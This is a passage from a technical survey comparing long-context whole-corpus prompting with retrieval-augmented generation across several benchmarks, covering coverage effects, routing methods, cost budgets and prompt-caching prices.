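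| Questions | Number | One-pass correct | Whole-corpus correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval had all the evidence | 80 | 72 (90%) | 73 (91%) |
| Retrieval missed some | 20 | 4 (20%) | 11 (55%) |
| All | 100 | 76 (76%) | 84 (84%) |

A tester can avoid this mistake by reporting results for both arms on both groups of questions. An oracle arm, in which the model reads only the gold evidence, also helps because it measures how well the model reads on every question.

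### A test with unequal pools

The MultiHop-RAG collection has 609 articles and about 1.2 million tokens, too many for a million-token window. Banerjee and colleagues therefore built a separate long prompt for each question from every article that contained a gold fact and 20 other articles picked at random. These prompts averaged about 58,000 tokens. The retrieval arm searched all 609 articles, in 256-token chunks. Both arms had to cite the lines that supported their answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first three models answered 50 questions, and the other three, whose weights are public, answered 200.

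| Model | Questions | Long prompt | Top 10 chunks | Top 200 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 86.0 | 60.0 | 76.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 82.0 | 48.0 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 78.0 | 44.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 54.0 | 41.5 | 52.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 200 | 88.5 | 52.5 | 74.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 200 | 48.2 | 28.5 | 28.5 |

With ten chunks, retrieval trailed by 26 to 34 points on the first three models. Banerjee and colleagues state that the arms did not draw on the same pool of articles, and that part of the gap comes from having to find the right articles among 609. A matched version would search only the 22 to 24 articles in each long prompt, leaving about 240 chunks to rank instead of 6,296. Retrieval would then probably find complete evidence far more often. They leave that test to future work.

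The model probably also had an easier reading task with the long prompt. The 20 extra articles were random, so most would have had little to do with the question, whereas the unneeded chunks were retrieved because they resembled the question. Chen and colleagues took more care over this in BrowseComp-Plus, which gives every system the same fixed collection, including documents chosen because they are easy to mistake for relevant ones.

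The 19% coverage figure describes all 2,255 questions, so it isn't comparable with these scores. On the 50 questions behind the 26-to-34-point gap, the top ten chunks had complete evidence for 14 (28%). GPT-5 answered 30 of the 50 correctly, so even if it got all 14 of those right, it also got at least 16 of the other 36 right. That makes g at least 44% for GPT-5, and the same calculation gives at least 28% for Sonnet and 22% for Gemini. Low coverage clearly reduced accuracy, but didn't limit it to the share of questions with complete evidence.

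With 200 chunks, the retrieval prompt nearly matched the long prompt in length and contained all the evidence for 45 of the 50 questions, but retrieval still scored 8 to 12 points lower. The other five questions are worth ten points, so they could explain most of the gap, but only if retrieval failed on nearly all of them and the long prompt didn't. More distracting text and broken-up articles probably contributed.

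The runs on 200 questions reduce the role of chance but still use the same unequal pools. In these runs, the gap also depends heavily on the prompt. When Banerjee and colleagues stopped asking for citations, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 54% to 75% with the long prompt but only from 41.5% to 47.5% with ten chunks, so its gap more than doubled. The long prompt's lead is also much less consistent when an answer counts only if it is correct and cites every gold line.

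### A test with the same eleven papers

In Banerjee and colleagues' second test, QASPER-MP, both arms did draw on the same documents. The researchers started from QASPER, a set of questions about research papers on language processing, and grouped each paper with ten others. They reworded each question to identify its paper the way a researcher might, by an author's surname or two or three words of the title. One arm received all eleven papers, and the other received the three highest-ranked paragraphs from them. GPT-5 scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

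The table shows average marks on the questions that the papers could answer. For retrieval, it shows the higher of two scores, one with the paragraphs in a plain list and one with them arranged under their paper's title and headings.

| Model | Answerable questions | Eleven papers | Best retrieval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38 | 0.605 | 0.553 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 0.671 | 0.539 | 0.13 |
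| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 | 0.697 | 0.566 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38 | 0.592 | 0.513 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38 | 0.658 | 0.539 | 0.12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 150 | 0.701 | 0.537 | 0.16 |
| GLM-5.2 | 150 | 0.735 | 0.477 | 0.26 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 150 | 0.523 | 0.450 | 0.07 |

The long prompt scored higher than retrieval with every model. The first five models were tested on only 38 questions, so a gap of 0.05 is two questions and a gap of 0.13 is five. They also all answered the same 38, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate tests would be. The runs on 150 questions are better evidence. Their gaps of 0.16 and 0.26 are unlikely to be due to chance, though Nemotron's 0.07 could be. Banerjee and colleagues give GLM-5.2's gap as 0.24, but their retrieval score comes from searching the full set of papers, so that figure isn't pool-matched. Over all questions, including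 those the papers could not answer, the first five models scored about the same with either method, because they refused more often with retrieval.

The paper gives the median long prompt as about 32,000 characters, which is under 3,000 characters for each of the eleven papers and far too short for full research papers. The intended unit is probably tokens. If the figure is correct as printed, the long prompts contained only part of each paper.

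The limit of three paragraphs explains some of retrieval's deficit. Banerjee and colleagues also gave the three open-weight models the ten best paragraphs from all 281 or so papers. The models scored 0.497, 0.497 and 0.433, compared with 0.497, 0.477 and 0.397 when given a plain list of three paragraphs from the right eleven papers. The seven extra paragraphs made up for searching a pool about 25 times as large. Ten paragraphs from the right eleven papers would probably have produced higher scores than either, but the test did not include that condition.

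### Titles and headings kept with the chunks

A paragraph cut from a paper usually doesn't name the paper, so a question that begins "In the Vietnamese Word Segmentation paper" gives the search engine little to match. Chunking can separate the P-40's name from its torque figure in the same way.

Banerjee and colleagues added each paper's title to its paragraphs before embedding them, then searched the full set of papers again with 200 questions. The share of questions for which the top ten results contained all the evidence rose from 43.5% to 61.0%. On answerable questions, four of the five models they tested gained 0.10 to 0.13 judge points, and Nemotron gained 0.03. The text passed to the models kept its old format, so the improvement came from better search.

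Both coverage figures are probably too high, because the 50 unanswerable questions, which have no gold evidence, appear to have been counted as fully covered. The share of individual gold paragraphs found was lower, at 30.6% before the change and 50.3% after, even though finding a whole set is normally harder than finding one paragraph in it. Without the unanswerable questions, "all" coverage would be about 25% before and 48% after, so the gain from adding titles would be larger.

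Showing titles and headings to the model after the search had a smaller and less consistent effect. In the eleven-paper test, arranging the three paragraphs under their paper's title, abstract and section headings raised the scores of four of the first five models by 0.04 to 0.09 and lowered Sonnet 4.5's by 0.04. Two of the open-weight models gained about 0.05 or less, and GLM-5.2's score didn't change.

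Titles help only when the query contains something that matches them. About half of the QASPER-MP questions named an author instead, so adding authors to the index might have helped further. For the torque question, a title would do little for one-pass retrieval because the technician never mentions the P-40, but it would help an agent, because the agent's second search includes "P-40".

Even with titles in the index, retrieval trailed the long prompt by 0.04 to 0.15 judge points. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this gap to the surrounding text that retrieval discards, such as definitions and details of method. That may be right, but retrieval searched 281 papers while the long prompt held eleven, so the larger pool could explain some or all of the gap. Searching the same eleven papers with titles in the index and ten paragraphs in the prompt would help separate the two explanations.

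## Whole-corpus prompting compared with one-pass retrieval

When a document collection fits in the prompt, whole-corpus prompting usually answers more questions correctly than one-pass retrieval. Its lead varies with the type of question, the model and the amount of text that search returns. With weak models, whole-corpus prompting can do much worse than one-pass retrieval.

### Three machines' manuals

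In June 2026, Hamilton and colleagues published a pool-matched comparison using their 162 expert-checked questions about three machines. The whole-corpus arm put the text of all three manuals in every prompt, which came to about 248,000 tokens. Two retrieval arms searched the same manuals, one by embeddings (semantic retrieval) and one by keywords, and their prompts averaged about 8,500 tokens. Each arm ran on two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and the cheaper GPT-5.4 nano, and GPT-5 Pro marked the resulting 972 answers.

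| Method | Mini correct | Nano correct | Both models | Median time | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-corpus prompting | 75.9% | 70.4% | 73.1% | 2.8 s | 4.7 s |
| Semantic retrieval | 67.3% | 63.6% | 65.4% | 4.0 s | 5.4 s |
| Keyword retrieval | 62.3% | 59.3% | 60.8% | 3.6 s | 5.1 s |

Whole-corpus prompting and semantic retrieval each gave 324 answers, and whole-corpus prompting got 25 more right, a lead of 7.7 percentage points. Nano with all the manuals even got five more questions right than mini with semantic retrieval, though chance could explain a difference that small.

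The judge also rated whether each answer was helpful, even if it missed a detail. On that measure, whole-corpus prompting's lead shrank to 3.7 points (77.8% against 74.1%), so some of retrieval's wrong answers were probably incomplete rather than useless.

The long prompts cost about 26 times as much per question but were no slower. Hamilton and colleagues suggest several reasons, including search time and caching by the vendor. Caching could matter a lot, because every prompt contained the same manuals in the same order. A technician who asks the first question of the day might wait longer than the reported times.

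Hamilton and colleagues attribute the accuracy gap to evidence the search methods did not retrieve. That is plausible, but they report neither coverage nor an oracle arm, so the model may also have misread passages it did receive. They chose these two search methods because both did well in earlier tests on the same benchmark. They did not try a larger model, a reranker or a larger top-k, any of which could change the gap.

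### Stronger models and better search

In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on 1,124 questions about 103 novels. They had a model write the questions and told it to make each one depend on several passages, or on several parts of one passage. They then dropped every question that any of four leading models could answer without the book. On the books that fit each model's context window, whole-book prompting averaged 62.4% and retrieval 51.5%. The table shows the models whose million-token windows could hold every book.

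| Model | Whole book correct | Retrieval correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 68.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 72.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.6% | 50.1% |

The stronger models gained far more from the whole book than GPT-4.1 mini did. But retrieval supplied only three 512-token chunks, with no reranker, from books that averaged more than 250,000 tokens. Across all the models in the study, retrieval scores ranged only from 43.5% to 52.3%, and on two-thirds of the questions either every model was right or every model was wrong. The search step evidently determined the score, so a stronger model couldn't improve it much. The whole book's lead of 20 or 30 points over three chunks is therefore weak evidence of how large its lead would be over twenty chunks.

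The prompts also differed, in that only the retrieval prompt let the model reply that its passages were insufficient. The reported error rates imply that GPT-4.1 gave this reply on about a third of the questions, and each one counted as wrong. Few blind guesses would have been right, since GPT-4.1 answered only 4.4% of the questions correctly without the book, but guesses based on partial evidence might have done better.

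A few models scored lower with the whole book than with retrieval, at least partly because of formatting errors. OpenAI's o1 got 51.7% with the whole book and 55.6% with retrieval, but 31.1% of its whole-book replies weren't in the required format. If the judge marked all of those wrong, o1 was right in about 75% of the rest.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* shows how a larger top-k can affect scores. The table gives Gemini 1.5 Pro's average score on seven datasets, with 300-word chunks.

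| Text supplied | Average score | Tokens, as share of whole text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 chunk | 20.2 | 5% |
| 5 chunks | 37.9 | 17% |
| 10 chunks | 41.2 | 42% |
| 50 chunks | 44.1 | 95% |
| Whole text | 45.5 | 100% |

Retrieving ten chunks instead of five narrowed a 7.6-point gap by 3.3 points. Fifty chunks nearly closed the gap, but the documents averaged only 3,600 to 18,400 words, so fifty chunks contained almost the whole text. In the three machine manuals, fifty chunks of that size would be about 20,000 tokens, or 8% of the text. Hamilton and colleagues could therefore have more than doubled the retrieved text and still kept the prompt short.

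Retrieving more chunks helps some models more than others. When Li and colleagues increased the number of chunks from 5 to 30 on the LaRA benchmark, Qwen 2.5 72B kept improving, while the 7B version improved at first and then got worse.

*Route Before Retrieve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) included a reranker in its retrieval arm and scored answers to LaRA questions from 0 to 4. With Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode, the whole text scored 3.51 and retrieval 3.33. With DeepSeek-R1, the scores were 3.44 and 3.38. The whole text therefore kept its lead over reranked retrieval with these two models, but the study had no retrieval arm without the reranker, so we can't tell how much reranking helped. Smaller models did better with retrieval. Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning scored 2.13 with the whole text and 2.70 with retrieval, and the 8B version scored 2.98 and 3.13. These averages include questions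 that the text can't answer, which tend to favour retrieval.

### Earlier comparisons

In 2023, retrieval looked like the better method. *Retrieval meets Long Context Large Language Models*, by Xu, Ping and colleagues, found that it improved even large models of the time, such as Llama 2 70B. The LaRA paper later objected that the texts in two of the earlier paper's datasets averaged only 4,912 and 6,592 tokens. Retrieving the usual 5 to 20 chunks can supply much of a text that short, so the test hardly separates retrieval from prompting with the whole text.

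By 2024 the result had reversed. On the seven datasets in the table above, *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* found that whole-text prompting beat retrieval by 3.6 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo, 7.6 with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 13.1 with GPT-4o. Retrieval typically failed on the multi-hop Wikipedia questions because it missed a passage that depended on an earlier step, and on stories usually because the text only implied the answer.

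The same paper shows how much retrieval depends on a question's wording. In one artificial test, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to find a passkey given in a sentence hidden in irrelevant text. When the question asked for "the passkey", the model was right 80.3% of the time with retrieval and 65.3% with the whole text. When it asked for "the special token hidden inside the texts", accuracy was 4.6% with retrieval and 69.3% with the whole text.

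LaRA, published in 2025, has 2,326 questions about novels, research papers and financial statements. Li and colleagues chose texts just short enough to fit context windows of 32,000 or 128,000 tokens, so that no text would be cut off. Retrieval combined embedding search with BM25 and supplied five 600-token chunks. The table averages results on the three types of question that the text can answer: lookups, comparisons and "reasoning" questions that need a calculation or an inference.

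| Model | Whole text, 32k | Retrieval, 32k | Whole text, 128k | Retrieval, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.5% | 65.9% | 77.3% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.2% | 67.1% | 72.5% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.2% | 64.8% | 71.0% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.7% | 61.5% | 70.6% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.4% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 63.4% | 56.9% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 52.8% | 54.0% | 47.6% |
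| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.9% | 55.4% | 51.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 43.7% | 39.8% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 37.8% | 53.9% | 15.4% | 51.8% |

Li and colleagues report that prompting with the whole text beat retrieval by 2.4 points at the shorter length but lost by 3.7 at the longer one, 128,000 tokens. The unanswerable questions caused this reversal. On the answerable questions, the whole text led by 6.7 points at the shorter length and 2.6 at the longer. The lead at the longer length is low because one model, Mistral Nemo, almost stopped working there. Without it, the average lead at that length would be 6.5 points.

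Most of that lead came from comparisons. Excluding Mistral Nemo, the two methods were within about two points of each other on lookups and reasoning at 128,000 tokens, while prompting with the whole text led by 18 points on comparisons. Li and colleagues found that some comparison questions gave little detail about one of the two things compared, and that others described them only in abstract terms. In both cases, the search had too little to match. Retrieval may also have had an advantage on lookups and reasoning, because GPT-4o wrote those questions from segments of about 10,000 tokens.

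Every model in these three studies is now old, and the largest context windows have grown from 128,000 tokens to a million in most product lines. But the split between strong and weak models reappears in the Qwen3 results, where models with up to 8 billion parameters did the same or worse with the whole text, while those with 30 billion or more did better. The GPT-5.4 results suggest that recent small commercial models can handle about 250,000 tokens, although OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes.

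### Position and length

A model may fail to use evidence that is in its prompt. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that models used information less well in the middle of a long prompt than near the start or end. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern on LaRA with whole-text prompting, where accuracy fell as the answer moved towards the centre of the document. With retrieval, accuracy showed no clear link to the answer's position.

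Position could also affect the result on the machine manuals. The order never changed, so the same manual was always in the middle. Rotating the order would show whether answers about that machine were worse because of its manual's position, but it would lose the caching discount.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, found that a longer input can by itself make a model perform worse. They took short problems that models can often solve and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the evidence, which came first, and the question, which came last. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word, to check that it could still find them.

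Llama 3.1 8B recited everything exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems padded with essays to 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on those problems still fell by 24.2% compared with the short versions. Because essays might distract a model, Du, Tian and colleagues replaced them with blank space, and accuracy still dropped. Even when the blank space came first and the evidence came directly before the question, accuracy fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B.

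Finally, they blocked the model's attention to the filler. The model could then attend to the same words as in the short version, and the only change was that the evidence and the question were 30,000 positions apart.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, short | Llama, 30,000 apart | Mistral 7B, short | Mistral, 30,000 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers from a list of 50 | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
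| School maths | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Writing code | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Du, Tian and colleagues link these losses to training, in which some distances between words are much more common than others. Training may include too few examples of combining facts that are far apart.

Larger models lost much less. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o dropped 7.0 points on school maths, 3.1 on code, 1.0 on multiple choice and nothing on addition. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6.2 points on maths and lost a few points on code and multiple choice. But Claude's multiple-choice score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Refusals or badly formatted answers are a more likely cause than poor reasoning. These three models did not undergo the recitation check, so the effect under perfect retrieval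 is established only for Llama and Mistral.

They also tested a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant evidence, then answers in a fresh prompt containing only that evidence and the question. On school maths problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained less on questions about several documents, from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000. The remedy works only if the model copies every passage it needs.

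None of these models dates from 2026, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. In the *SagaScale* test, Du, Hu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy stayed stable as they included longer books, up to a million tokens, while GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse on CorpusQA's aggregation questions at a million tokens than at 128,000. Those longer texts also had more figures to collect, so length alone may not explain the drop.

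The 2026 models in the tests by Hamilton and colleagues and by Banerjee and colleagues did better with the long prompt than with retrieval, so the benefit of the extra evidence outweighed any harm from the prompt's length. The tests didn't measure that harm, which would require an oracle arm on the same questions.

How much harm whole-corpus prompting can absorb depends on the search it competes with. Let o be the oracle arm's accuracy and d the accuracy lost to the long prompt, with c and g as before. If retrieval reads complete evidence as well as the oracle arm does, whole-corpus prompting wins when:

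d < (1 − c)(o − g)

Raising coverage from 80% to 95% in the earlier example would lower the limit from 14 points to 3.5. A reranker or a larger top-k can therefore change which method wins, even if long prompts do no more harm than before.

### Choosing a method for each question

*Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* found that the two methods gave identical answers to 63% of questions, and some of these shared answers were wrong. Any gap in average scores therefore comes from the other 37%. If the average gap is 7.6 points, the gap on those questions is about 21 points.

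The machine-manual test shows the same thing in more detail. Hamilton and colleagues report how many questions each method alone got right, and the numbers that both or neither got right can be calculated from the totals.

| | Semantic retrieval right | Semantic retrieval wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole corpus right** | 185 | 52 |
| **Whole corpus wrong** | 27 | 60 |

The methods differed in 79 of 324 cases, or 24%. Li, Cao and colleagues found a similar rate, 26%, on their older datasets. Average scores can be close even when the methods differ in many cases, because wins for one cancel wins for the other. If each method had been the only one right in 52 cases, the averages would have been equal.

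These 27 cases are also the reason to consider routing, in which software sends each question to the method that seems more likely to answer it correctly. A perfect router would have been right in 264 cases, or 81.5%, compared with 73.1% for always using the whole corpus. No real router could reach that figure, because language models vary from run to run. Two runs of the same method would also differ on some questions, and nothing in the question would predict which run was right.

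*Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* proposes Self-Route, which tries retrieval first. The model either answers from the retrieved chunks or labels the question unanswerable, in which case the software sends it the whole text. On the seven datasets, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions from the chunks. It scored 43.3 with Self-Route, compared with 37.9 for retrieval alone and 45.5 for the whole text, and used 39% of the tokens that whole-text prompting would have needed. GPT-4o answered from the chunks less often and nearly matched its whole-text score, 46.8 against 47.0, with 61% of the tokens.

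Self-Route depends on the model detecting when the retrieved passages lack information it needs to answer. On the torque question, Self-Route supplies all the manuals only if the model declines to answer, so a model that gives another pump's figure will not receive them.

Chen, Li and colleagues use a router, Pre-Route, to choose a method before any search takes place. The router receives the question, the document's length and opening lines, and details such as the document type and task type, then works through written guidelines to make its choice. The table shows results on LaRA questions, scored from 0 to 4, with Qwen3-235B as the router.

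| Method | DeepSeek-R1 score | Sent to whole text | Qwen3-235B score | Sent to whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always retrieval | 3.38 | 0% | 3.33 | 0% |
| Always whole text | 3.44 | 100% | 3.51 | 100% |
| Self-Route | 3.36 | 31% | 3.34 | 34% |
| Pre-Route, length and opening only | 3.42 | 20% | 3.39 | 23% |
| Pre-Route, all details | 3.47 | 27% | 3.43 | 27% |

The row with all details overstates how well the router would work on real users' questions, which don't come with task labels. One of LaRA's task types consists entirely of unanswerable questions, so the label can indicate that retrieval is the better choice. Given only the length and opening lines, Pre-Route still beat Self-Route while sending fewer questions to the whole text. But with Qwen3-235B it recovered only a third of the gap between the two fixed methods.

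Chen, Li and colleagues had also written the guidelines using LaRA's training questions. On LongBench-v2, a multiple-choice benchmark they had not used in writing them, Pre-Route's advantage over Self-Route was smaller. DeepSeek-R1 got 55% right with Pre-Route and 54% with Self-Route, and Pre-Route used the whole text for more questions (40% against 35%). With Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode, both routers scored 50%, and Pre-Route used the whole text less often (38% against 47%).

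A router that chooses in advance also has trouble with questions that look simpler than they are. The technician's torque question seems to be a lookup, which would favour retrieval, but only the washer's parts list shows that the question requires a second manual.

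## Equal budgets and equal tuning

Two arms can answer the same questions from the same documents with very different resources. One may read thirty times as much text as the other, or use a pipeline that took a month to tune. An equal budget can mean the same number of tokens read per question, the same cost per question, the same response time, or the same engineering effort to set up.

A different system can win under each of these four budgets. Suppose the bottling company tests the systems below and gets the results shown, which are invented. The small model costs $1 per million input tokens and the large one costs $10.

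| System | Correct | Tokens read | Input cost | Time | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus, small model | 80% | 600,000 | 60¢ | 8 s | 1 day |
| One-pass, default settings, small model | 70% | 2,000 | 0.2¢ | 2 s | 2 days |
| One-pass, tuned, large model | 84% | 8,000 | 8¢ | 5 s | 20 days |
| Agent, small model | 82% | 30,000 | 3¢ | 15 s | 5 days |

The tuned pipeline wins with a limit of 10,000 tokens per question, but the agent wins with a limit of five cents per question. If the technician needs an answer within three seconds, only the default pipeline is fast enough, though it is the least accurate of the four. If the company can spare only one day for set-up, it has to use whole-corpus prompting.

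A token limit makes little sense for comparing whole-corpus prompting with retrieval. Whole-corpus prompting would have to leave out most of the manuals at 10,000 tokens, and retrieval would return all of them at 600,000. A token limit works better for comparing one retrieval system with another. Money and time are also partly interchangeable. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 50% discount for jobs that can wait, and a doubled price for a mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that writes up to 2.5 times as fast.

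### Accuracy-cost curves

A tester can run each method at several settings and plot accuracy against cost, instead of choosing one limit. One setting dominates another if it is at least as accurate, costs no more, and is better on at least one of the two measures. The settings that no other setting dominates form the accuracy-cost curve, also called the Pareto frontier. Readers can then look up the best option for their budget.

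Four of the six settings in the machine-manual test by Hamilton and colleagues are on the cost-accuracy curve. Keyword retrieval is not on it because semantic retrieval was more accurate and cost no more.

| Setting | Correct | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic retrieval, GPT-5.4 nano | 63.6% | $0.0019 |
| Semantic retrieval, GPT-5.4 mini | 67.3% | $0.0070 |
| Whole corpus, GPT-5.4 nano | 70.4% | $0.0498 |
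| Whole corpus, GPT-5.4 mini | 75.9% | $0.1864 |

On mini, switching from semantic retrieval to the whole corpus gave 14 more correct answers out of 162 and cost $29 more. That is about $2 per extra correct answer, which is cheap if a wrong answer could injure someone.

The test included no setup that cost between 0.7 and 5 cents. Retrieval with five times as much text would cost about three cents on mini, and retrieval with the larger GPT-5.4 would cost a little over two. If either scored above 70.4%, it would be both cheaper and more accurate than whole-corpus prompting on nano.

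Accuracy-cost curves can also cross. *Agentic AutoRAG* (Strand, Jakob and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that search for good one-pass settings, using 250 healthcare documents. Its own program, which uses a language model to choose what to try next, reached 77% accuracy at $0.00074 per question. The best statistical search peaked at 71.5%, at $0.00128 per question. But the statistical search was more accurate between about $0.0001 and $0.00024 per question, so a test at a single price in that range would have reversed the ranking.

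### Passages in document order

Retrieval systems usually list chunks of text by relevance, which shuffles the text. Yu and colleagues put the retrieved chunks back in their original order. With eight 128-token chunks, this made little difference to Llama 3.1 70B. With 128 chunks, it raised the F1 score from 38.4 to 44.4, and on multiple-choice questions with 192 chunks, it raised accuracy from 81.2% to 88.7%.

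Scores rose and then fell as Yu and colleagues added chunks. Llama 3.1 8B did best with 16,000 tokens, and the 70B model with 32,000 or 48,000, depending on the dataset. They found these peaks on the same questions they used for the final scores, while the long prompt had only one setting. That gives retrieval some advantage over the long prompt, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the two orderings.

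Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, used the same idea to test whether complicated pipelines are worth using. Their simple method, DOS RAG (for "document's original structure"), cuts a text into chunks of up to 100 tokens, keeping sentences whole where possible, and ranks them by embedding similarity. It then takes the highest-ranked chunks until it reaches a token budget, and puts them back in document order.

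They compared it with three other retrieval methods. Vanilla RAG is identical except that it leaves the chunks in order of similarity. RAPTOR searches model-written summaries as well as chunks. ReadAgent has a model divide the text into pages and write a short gist of each, then choose up to six pages to reread for each question. Every method had the same token budgets, from 500 to 40,000 depending on the benchmark, except ReadAgent, which ran at its default settings.

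The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on 229 multiple-choice questions from ∞Bench, whose texts average 184,000 tokens. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Token budget | DOS RAG | Vanilla RAG | RAPTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 75.6% | 76.2% | 73.8% |
| 5,000 | 85.9% | 82.6% | 79.0% |
| 10,000 | 90.0% | 86.0% | 82.4% |
| 20,000 | 91.4% | 86.9% | 84.4% |
| 30,000 | 93.1% | 87.8% | 85.0% |
| 40,000 | 91.9% | 86.6% | 85.9% |

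ReadAgent scored 90.3% but read 86,000 tokens per question, more than eight times as many as DOS RAG needed to score 90.0%. With GPT-4o mini, DOS RAG peaked at 84.1% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 81.6% with 40,000, so the best amount of text depends on the model. ReadAgent scored 76.2% with GPT-4o mini.

The order was similar on NarrativeQA, which has 10,391 usable questions about books and film scripts. With GPT-4o mini, DOS RAG had an F1 score of 22.1 with a 20,000-token budget, and ReadAgent had 21.0 with about 34,000 tokens. The best scores for vanilla RAG and RAPTOR were 19.5 and 17.9, respectively.

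Laitenberger and colleagues tested the full document only on QuALITY, whose texts run from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o scored 91.2% with the full document. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, DOS RAG scored 90.4%, vanilla RAG 85.9% and RAPTOR 84.9%. ReadAgent scored 87.4% with about 4,200 tokens, and DOS RAG scored 88.9% with 4,000. GPT-4o mini scored about the same with DOS RAG (81.2%) as with the full document (81.0%).

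A budget of 8,000 tokens holds nearly all of a QuALITY text. At that budget, DOS RAG produces almost the same prompt as the full document, and vanilla RAG produces the same text shuffled. QuALITY is therefore of little use for comparing retrieval with whole-text prompting, but it isolates the effect of order well. Shuffling lowered GPT-4o's score by about 4.5 points.

RAPTOR easily beat ordinary embedding search when Li, Cao and colleagues chose a retriever for their 12-dataset comparison, but it did poorly when Laitenberger and colleagues gave it and vanilla RAG the same embedding model, chunks and token budgets. A difference in any of these could explain the earlier result.

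The token budgets cover only what the model reads when answering. RAPTOR and ReadAgent also need a model to read and summarize every document beforehand, so counting that preprocessing would favour DOS RAG even more. The tests used one document at a time. With 60 manuals, the order between manuals is arbitrary, but keeping each manual's passages in their original order could still keep the heading "P-40" next to its torque table.

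### Prompt caching

Hamilton and colleagues' whole-corpus prompts averaged 247,754 input tokens, which cost $0.1858 at GPT-5.4 mini's price of $0.75 per million. The answer brought the total to $0.1864. Semantic retrieval on the same model cost $0.0070, hence the 26-fold difference.

These figures use the full price for every token. But the order of the manuals never changed, so if the question came last, the vendor could have cached nearly the whole prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 mini* lists a cached price of $0.075 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal rate, and no separate fee for storing the text. With caching, a question would cost about $0.0192, only 2.7 times as much as retrieval.

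The saving depends on how often the cache still holds the manuals. If a share h of questions find them there, the cost ratio is about:

26.6 − 23.9h

Whole-corpus prompting costs about 15 times as much as retrieval when h is 0.5, and about 5 times as much when h is 0.9. According to OpenAI, cached text on GPT-5.4 mini typically expires after 5 to 10 minutes without use and lasts an hour at most. A tester who sends 162 questions quickly may get the caching discount on nearly all of them, while a workshop that asks one question every half hour would almost never get it. Costs measured during a test can therefore be far lower than costs in real use.

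Newer models have different discounts. The table applies December 2026 prices from Anthropic and the prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models* to the same prompts. It assumes that every model splits the text into the same number of tokens, and it leaves out the costs of generating the answer and filling the cache.

| Model | Whole corpus, uncached | Whole corpus, cached | Semantic retrieval | Cached ratio |
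|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18.6¢ | 1.86¢ | 0.63¢ | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 24.8¢ | 1.24¢ | 0.84¢ | 1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 198¢ | 4.96¢ | 6.72¢ | 0.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.4¢ | 1.24¢ | 0.08¢ | 15 |

On Claude Fable 5.2, a cached token costs a fortieth of the normal price, so reading all three manuals from the cache costs less than reading 8,399 fresh tokens of search results. But storing the manuals for five minutes costs $2.48. The company would need about 137 more questions, with no gap longer than five minutes, before whole-corpus prompting became cheaper overall. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the five minutes start when the request starts, so a slow answer uses up some of that time.

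For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic charges five times as much for the whole request once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count toward that limit. Even with perfect caching, whole-corpus prompting on this model costs about 15 times as much as retrieval.

Until the end of 2026, Google charges about 12 cents an hour to keep the three manuals cached on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each question that uses the cached manuals saves about 17 cents, so one question an hour is enough to cover the storage charge.

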